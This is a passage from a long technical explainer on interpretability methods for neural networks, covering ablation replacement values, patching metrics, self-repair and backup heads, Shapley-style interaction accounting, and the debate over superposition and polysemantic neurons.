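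The choice of replacement values affects results more when researchers keep a small circuit and replace everything else than when they replace only a few components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions by using activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. With averages instead, accuracy fell to zero for two circuits, in Gemma and Llama models, but a third, in a smaller Llama model, still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges replaced. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a similar contrast. When he replaced a few important components with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, the prediction changed at rates within seven percentage points of each other. The choice mattered much more when he kept only a few components and replaced the rest.

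### States the network never enters

In the tiny network, *h*₁ is always 1 or −1, so even its average of 0.5 is a value it never takes. More extreme values can be misleading. At its normal values, *h*₁ can't turn the output on by itself, but forcing it to 3 on the input where both parts are −1 gives ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1, which makes it look as if it can.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem in a real network when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). One swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The other adds large random numbers to the word's embedding, which produces inputs unlike any the network saw in training. After each kind of corruption, the researchers restored clean activations in groups of adjacent MLP layers to see which groups recovered the right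 answer.

For factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Earlier researchers had used such peaks as evidence that the middle MLP layers recall facts. With word swaps, the peak was barely visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps gave the sharper peak.

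In the Mary-and-John circuit, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, "Mary", on clean prompts. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" made "John" the correct answer, and the name movers gave it the attention that "Mary" had received. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only 49% of it after noise. The cause seems to be that noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information about which name was repeated.

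Gentler interventions can also produce unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods, including one that only shifts an activation along the average difference between two conditions. All three moved activations further from their normal distribution than normal samples are from each other. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a shift may be harmless if later parts ignore the directions in which the activation moved. It may also be "pernicious", producing the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the output alone, and for a real network they have no list of which interventions worked for the right reason.

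### How to score the output

Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of scoring the same patched runs. For the factual prompts, they summed the effects of the MLP layers at the subject's last token and compared that total with the total for its middle tokens. With word swaps, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of measure changed which tokens appeared to matter more.

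Measuring probability can also miss parts that work against the right answer. After the second "John" became "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, and patching couldn't lower it by more than that because a probability can't be negative. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two known to lower the correct name's logit, scored −0.022 and went undetected. When all three names changed to unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability measure missed both heads, though the logit difference still detected them.

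Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference. A single raw logit can also mislead because, according to Oskin, removing parts tends to shrink the residual stream. The rescaling step before the logits then divides by a smaller number, so all the logits grow together. As a result, removing the parts of GPT-2 that contributed most to a token appeared to raise that token's logit. Oskin corrects for this by subtracting the logit of the strongest competing token.

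Another option, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. It can detect changes that comparing two names would miss, but it also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the question.

Accuracy, like the yes-or-no column in the table, changes only when the top answer changes. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Removing eight heads chosen for this task eliminated 73% of the shift in logit difference between prompts with four and twelve supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 15 points from about 77%, where guessing scores 50%. Similarly, a shop that records only which product its network lists first could miss a part that changes many products' scores but not which product comes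 first.

### Damaging a working run or restoring a damaged one

A tiny network that acts as an AND gate needs both of its parts, so damaging one turns the output off, but restoring one when both are damaged doesn't turn it back on. An OR gate needs only one part, so damaging one has no effect, and restoring one when both are damaged brings back the whole output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses these two cases to show why a search that damages parts can miss some that a search that restores them finds, and vice versa.

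*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of gate, which sums its inputs, and shows that damaging parts of a working run finds all the inputs of AND gates and adding gates but not those of OR gates. In the Mary-and-John circuit, backup heads can copy the name if the main ones are missing, so damaging one head at a time would tend to miss the backups.

The direction also matters when researchers test a whole circuit. They can run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, or run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. Both tests are meant to show whether the circuit can produce the answer. But Miller and colleagues point out that in the first test, the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit. The second test prevents this by corrupting those connections, so a circuit could pass one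 test and fail the other.

The result also depends on which word researchers corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching heads one at a time found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" alters which name is repeated, while changing the other two words alters the names the network has to copy, so the experiments trace different information.

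### Parts that act through other parts

Oskin's method ranks parts only by their direct effects. He trained a network with the same architecture as GPT-2 small and split it into 46,080 components, each either a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. He scored each component by direct logit attribution for the predicted token. For a typical prediction, the 53 highest-ranked components were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution from all components.

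That count depends heavily on how he added up the scores. Most contributions cancel, and those against the predicted token typically totaled twenty times the net. When he ignored the signs and counted the components that make up 90% of the total size of all contributions, the count rose from 53 to 23,971. Oskin defends the smaller count by arguing that most of the cancelling contributions come from general maintenance of the residual stream. The ranking identifies components that matter, because removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing randomly chosen ones changed at most 5%.

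But Oskin concedes that a part that acts only by changing what later parts compute can never enter this ranking, "however much the prediction turns on it". His experiments show that such parts can have a large effect. When he removed the eight earlier components that contributed most to a component's input, that component's activation fell to 34% of normal, while removing eight random ones left it unchanged. Tracing inputs back in this way for two steps from the 53 components expanded the set to more than 700.

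Even this larger set leaves out some indirect effects, because the trace does not follow attention back to earlier tokens. In the Mary-and-John circuit, it would miss the heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John". Direct scores are also biased towards late layers. Oskin's method gave the later half of the network about twice as much credit as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components from each half changed similar shares of predictions (32% and 29%).

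### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Testing a circuit's faithfulness involves several of these choices. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to preserve 87% of the logit difference.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did replacing activations at every token instead of only where a head was inactive in the circuit. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific tokens, had a median well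 over 100%.

The score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first, and on a few prompts the percentage reached tens of thousands.

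No replacement value always gives the strictest test. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the Mary-and-John circuit scored lower with activations from individual prompts than with averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the opposite from a search for circuits in networks with few nonzero weights. Activation patching made good scores easier to reach but produced "qualitatively unsatisfying" circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones.

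### When different scores are all correct

Miller and colleagues argue that many of these scores are correct answers to different questions. To study how GPT-2 small predicts that the next word is a name, a researcher can use zero ablation, which removes a part's contribution to that prediction along with everything else it contributes. To study only how the network predicts "Mary" rather than "John", the researcher should replace the part's output with its average over similar sentences, which preserves the information that a name comes next. The same reasoning applies to direct and total effects, and to damaging and restoring runs.

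This explains the compiled network well, because both circuits follow from a known program. It doesn't explain why the Mary-and-John circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues used more sentences to calculate the averages, since changing the sample size isn't meant to change the question. It also doesn't justify using tests that disrupt the mechanism they are meant to measure, as random noise seems to have done to the name movers. And it can't explain why methods that estimate the same effect disagree. EAP-IG and RelP, for example, agree only weakly.

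Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. Under the same test, the middle half of the Mary-and-John circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit can behave unlike the network on many prompts even when its average score is near 100%.

Some errors remain whichever replacement value researchers choose. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four replacement rules, while ranking them by removing heads in combination scored at least 0.94 with all four.

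## Why can removing an important part change so little?

As with the OR gate in the previous section, removing parts one at a time can miss them completely if two parts do the same job. Take a network with two parts and the output

*y* = min(1, *h*₁ + *h*₂)

where both parts equal 1, so *y* = 1. Setting *h*₁ to zero leaves *y* at 1, and so does setting *h*₂ to zero, but setting both to zero brings *y* down to 0. The gradient gives no warning. The sum is 2, and *y* stays flat until the sum drops below 1, so the slope is zero for both parts. Ablation and attribution patching therefore score each part at zero, although the two together produce the whole output.

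### Interactions

In the ReLU network of the earlier sections, the single effects added up to more than the joint effect. Here they add up to less. Write *e*(*M*) for the output lost when a researcher removes the set of parts *M*. The pairwise interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses:

*I*₁₂ = *e*(1, 2) − *e*(1) − *e*(2)

For this network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive interaction means that either part can compensate for the loss of the other. In the ReLU network, removing either part causes a loss of 1, and so does removing both. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which means that each part's contribution depends on the other. The interaction is zero when the loss from removing both parts equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

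Testing pairs is not always enough. If *y* = min(1, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃) and all three parts equal 1, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three costs 1, and that loss is a three-way interaction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the general formula for a set *T*, where *A* runs over all the subsets of *T* and |*T*| is the number of parts in it:

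*I*(*T*) = sum over *A* of (−1)^(|*T*| − |*A*|) · *e*(*A*)

The joint loss of a set is exactly the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, but there are too many subsets to measure them all in a real network. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets in total.

### Shapley values

A researcher who wants one score per part has to divide these joint effects among the parts. The usual proposal is the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a network, this means removing the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the loss that each part's removal causes. In the two-part network, removing the first part causes no loss and removing the second causes a loss of 1, whichever order is used, so each part's Shapley value is ½. Splitting every interaction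 equally among the parts involved gives the same values.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. Splitting an interaction equally is still a stipulation. Giving the earlier part all the credit would break one of the conditions, but no experiment on the network would prove that choice wrong.

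The values also discard information. Both parts of the ReLU network get ½ as well (the single loss of 1 plus half of the interaction of −1), yet there removing one part destroys the output and here it does nothing. Nor do Shapley values show which part was active. Consider

*y* = *h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁) · *h*₂

with both parts again equal to 1. In the normal run, *h*₁ supplies the whole output and the second term is zero. If *h*₁ goes to zero, the second term supplies the output instead. Removing parts gives the same results as in the first network, so each part again gets ½, although only one of them contributes normally.

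### The Hydra effect

That last network is a simple case of self-repair, in which later parts partly compensate for a removed part. Wang and colleagues saw it in the backup name movers of GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with the Chinchilla design. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced a whole layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded the logit of the model's top answer.

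McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since later layers would also lose an input they rely on. For most layers, it was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed far more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit, which they called erasure. These layers lowered it less after the removal.

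In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers removed whole layers, the amount of compensation closely tracked the removed layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variation at layer 23 of 32. Almost all of the response to removing layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less, and very little came from another layer taking over.

A researcher who only removes the earlier part can't always tell erasure from takeover, because the output can stay the same in both cases. In erasure, a later part always subtracts whatever the earlier part adds, so the contribution never reaches the output. In takeover, the contribution normally reaches the output, and a later part replaces it if the earlier part is removed.

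Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail, but they did not test this.

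### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models on ordinary text, typically a million tokens of it. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

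Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was partial. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a significant direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to what happened when the researchers removed the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they described two mechanisms behind it.

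The first is the rescaling step before the logits, which enlarges all the logits when a removal shrinks the residual stream. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the rescaling divisor falls by about 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. The loss is then 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has changed its output. This step offset roughly 30% of heads' direct effects across many layers, measured on the tokens where those effects were largest. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda had to cap extreme ratios for single tokens.

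The second mechanism is also erasure, but by single neurons, a few of which can do much of the erasing. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, the strongest neuron offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. These neurons are hard to list in advance because they differ from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also speculate about why spare capacity exists. Each layer may refine a draft answer in the stream, so that a later head makes a needed change if an earlier one has not made it. When they gave the backup name movers the stream that the main name movers normally receive, the backups started copying names, which supports this explanation. However, induction heads don't seem to have replacements, which is evidence against it.

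Some researchers are not very worried about self-repair when looking for circuits. A few attention heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when other parts of the network partly compensate for their removal. The errors should mostly affect borderline heads. Backup heads are harder to find because they may have little effect until another part fails.

### Conditional co-ablation

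*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) starts from the three name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. In its tests on GPT-2 small, the correct name's logit normally exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Setting the outputs of all three name movers to zero reduced this margin by only 0.28. The table shows each group of heads' direct contribution to the margin.

| Heads | Before removal | After removal |
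|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Actual margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The paper attributes the compensation to the eight backup heads, but in its own data they supplied slightly less than half of what the heads contributed, gaining 1.11 while the other heads gained 1.17. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already seen weaken when the name movers were missing.

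The backups still matter. Removing only the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, removing only the backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing both lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than their separate effects combined. About half of the original margin remained after both groups were removed, so the eleven heads are not the whole mechanism.

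The method asks which heads become important once a known set *S* has failed. For every other head *u*, the researchers measure the effect of removing it twice, first in the intact network and then with *S* already removed. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(*u*) = *E*(effect of removing *u* after *S*) − *E*(effect of removing *u* alone)

To calculate *E*, they take the change in each token's logit, subtract the average change, and square the result. They average the squares over tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the normal run, and then average over prompts. Shifting all logits equally therefore adds nothing to *E*, and changes to the logits of likely tokens get the most weight. Subtracting the first measurement removes any importance the head already had.

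The paper proves that some backups cannot be detected without this second measurement. Its construction amounts to the network *y* = *h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁) · *h*₂ with an extra part, *h*₃, that nothing uses. In the normal run, *h*₂ and *h*₃ have the same activation, the same gradient of zero, and the same effect of zero when removed, so any score computed from those three values must rate them equally. Once *h*₁ is removed, however, the output depends only on *h*₂.

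A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link it to members of *S*. In the network with three interchangeable parts, removing *h*₁ and *h*₂ together reveals the importance of *h*₃, which no test of pairs could find. However, the sum doesn't show which interactions produced it, and some of them may cancel each other out.

On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, a score of 0.941. The best standard attribution method on the intact network, a variant of attribution patching, scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so much of the improvement came from comparing the two states. A version restricted to pairs scored 0.927, so interactions beyond pairs added little. Despite the high overall score, only four of the eight backups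 ranked among the top eight heads.

The result depends on supplying the right heads. The researchers also tried sixteen wrong sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused. These sets averaged about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Real backups are also easier to detect than the one in the proof. They already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without removing anything, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name scored 0.96. The proof covers neither ranking, because the first compares heads with each other and the second requires knowing which token is the answer.

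To check that the selected heads produce the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held and 0.27 for random heads. Evidence from other tests is weaker. Across twelve tests with four kinds of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and its contribution to the repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the method's chosen heads along with the main heads always did more damage than removing random heads with them, but on average it did about as much as removing those chosen by the attribution-patching variant.

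### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that when a network seems to repair itself, the compensating parts are doing what they did before. They were already pushing against the signal, and they push less when it weakens. This extends the erasure idea to self-repair in general.

They tested it on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". The researchers call these neurons the core.

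Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it. If a core neuron has activation *a* on a statement and *a′* on its partner, they set it to

(*a* + *a′*)/2 + *λ* · (*a* − *a′*)/2

where *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at *λ* = 0 it doesn't distinguish the two statements, and at *λ* = −1 it has its partner's value. If *a* is 3 and *a′* is 1, these doses correspond to activations of 3, 2 and 1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2. It doesn't just delete the signal, as a researcher might assume, but reverses it to twice its normal strength.

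At each dose, the researchers measured how much some later part *r* contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by giving *r* the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the corresponding dose, and recording how far the verdict margin fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

*E* = own + *γλ*

Here "own" is what the part contributes at dose 0, and *γ* is how strongly its contribution depends on the core's signal. For one neuron in the Mistral model, own is −0.39 and *γ* is −0.40. In the normal run, the neuron contributes −0.79, which pushes the output away from the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at dose 0 and almost zero at dose −1. A researcher who deleted the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might call this a repair, although the neuron would still be pushing away from the correct verdict,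 only less strongly.

Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight. They call one with a positive slope a relay because it passes the signal on. They examined 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They count 68 as following the law, 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

A direction counts if its slope is reliably different from zero, even if its response is not a straight line, so the count is less strict than it sounds. The label "counterweight" is also loose. For one attention direction in Mistral, own is 0.30 and *γ* is −0.08, so it helps the correct verdict by 0.22 in the normal run. It helps more as the core weakens, which is closer to what most people would call a backup.

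The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it at doses 1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after allowing for measurement noise. The response is therefore smooth, but the test gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a gentle curve. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

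That limit matters because ordinary ablations often produce doses outside the range. When the researchers replaced name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small with its average, the dose was out of range for 40% of the prompt pairs. Uncontrolled doses could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, since a part with a fixed slope would seem to repair a lot on one prompt and little on the next. This explanation remains a conjecture because ordinary text has no true and false partners to define the dose.

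Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on the Mary-and-John circuit, whose heads other researchers had already labelled. They varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

### What would decide between the two accounts

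The two papers' findings differ less than their wording suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes its backups as dormant, but it also reports weakening the name movers in steps of a quarter. With each step, the average loss from removing a backup rose by a nearly equal amount, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These numbers fit a linear increase in the backups' effect better than a sudden activation.

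A straight line can also come from a dormant backup, a part that is idle in the normal run and takes over completely when another part fails. In *y* = *h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁) · *h*₂, the contribution of *h*₂ is 1 − *h*₁, which is zero in the normal run and rises linearly as *h*₁ falls.

The real disagreement is about parts that respond to a large loss but not to a small one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that finding a part that has almost no slope in the normal run but becomes active under ablation would refute their account in that setting. They say their results don't rule out such a part.

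*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses head 10.6 as its example of a dormant backup because the head's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the three name movers were missing. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, with a standard error of 0.007, which they could not distinguish from zero. However, the first study set three heads to zero and measured a direct effect, while the second adjusted two heads and measured a total effect. With a different reference run, all ten heads in the second study had reliable slopes.

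A decisive experiment would weaken the same three name movers in many small steps and measure each backup separately, using both kinds of effect. Researchers could estimate each head's slope from the smallest changes and use it to predict the head's effect when the name movers' signal is gone. If the predictions held, the dose account would explain the backups. If a head's effect stayed flat and then rose sharply, the head would have a threshold, which the dose account doesn't include. The existing data can't show whether any head has one, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to widely spaced doses, and the gradual test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* averages over eight heads, which could hide a threshold in one of them.

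### Repair in larger models

Both kinds of compensation may well be present in the same network. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured them separately in November 2026 while studying compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts. They used the Mary-and-John task and removed the heads that retrieve the correct name. Their accounting is

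harm to the margin = contribution removed − release − backup − rescaling

"Release" is how much copy-suppression heads, including the negative name movers, reduce their opposition. "Backup" is the net change in everything else that remains.

When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up 0.97 of the lost contribution. Backup supplied 0.51, release 0.32, and rescaling most of the remainder. This is evidence that the heads already known to suppress the answer don't explain all of the repair. It doesn't refute the dose account, because some of the backup could have come from other, unidentified parts that had been opposing the answer.

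Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed enough heads from each model to cut the direct contribution to the margin by 0.5. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the remaining parts restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, they restored only about 0.12.

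Both sources of repair were weaker in the largest model. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 0.2 from the margin, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model, so the margin could recover less when these heads subtracted less. In a second test with a somewhat larger loss, the remaining attention heads offset about 80% of the loss left after this recovery in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest.

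The same thing happens with compression. In the smallest model, storing each weight of ten retrieval heads in only four bits reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 but the margin by only 0.54. An engineer who tested this on a small model could conclude that the heads tolerate compression well, and then find that a larger model loses much more.

Model size can't be the only influence on repair. When McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a Chinchilla model with seven billion weights, the model restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts. Pythia-12B is larger, but it restored only about a quarter of the loss on the Mary-and-John task.

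## Does each neuron or attention head have one job?

A neuron's score is easiest to interpret if the neuron always does the same thing. In an image classifier, a large effect from a neuron that responds only to cats would suggest that the network relied on evidence of a cat. But some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, appear to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

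### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. They propose that a network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, a pattern across several neurons, instead of its own neuron. They demonstrated this in tiny networks that squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to recover the list:

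*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* says how strongly each feature is present, each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a set of constants. Suppose there are three features but only two neurons, *A* and *B*, and *b* is zero. The three directions can point 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the neurons' activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, which is called interference.

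| Features present | *A* | *B* | Recovered features | Recovered with *A* set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the squared error summed over the three features averages 0.00015. Giving two features a neuron each and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each feature is present half the time, superposition does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained such networks. When features were common, the networks stored only the most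 important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them despite the interference. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

The last column of the table shows why superposition would make a neuron's score hard to read. Removing *A* eliminates feature 1 but weakens feature 2 by only a quarter. But when both features are present, removing *A* strengthens feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75, because feature 1 no longer interferes with it. Each of these effects is exact, but their average would not describe the effect on any particular input.

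Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. One alternative is that the features don't interfere with each other but also don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two neurons can represent two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) without interference, but each neuron responds to both features. The usual response to superposition is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features.

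### The argument that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence, some of which he had helped produce at OpenAI. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, he now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

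The essay also revisits the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination of neurons. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His most informative experiment was on the last layer of InceptionV1, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition occurs because a network has too few neurons, neurons in the small versions should mix more unrelated things. He reports that they instead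 covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This tests the hypothesis, but the results depend on his own judgement of what counts as interpretable.

For language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more inputs through small, sensible steps, until some of those inputs look unrelated. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

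In newer models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

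The two figures come from different models and different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, could have one job or three, depending on how strictly one judges. It responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". His tool had missed that pattern because it looked only at earlier text.

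Other researchers quoted in the same summary are less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

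Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes independent tests of his findings more valuable, though it isn't evidence against them.

### Goodfire's measurements and the replies

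Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first asked how many neurons the model needs at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the parts that caused them and the parts that used the result. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that is occasionally used for tornadoes.

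Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
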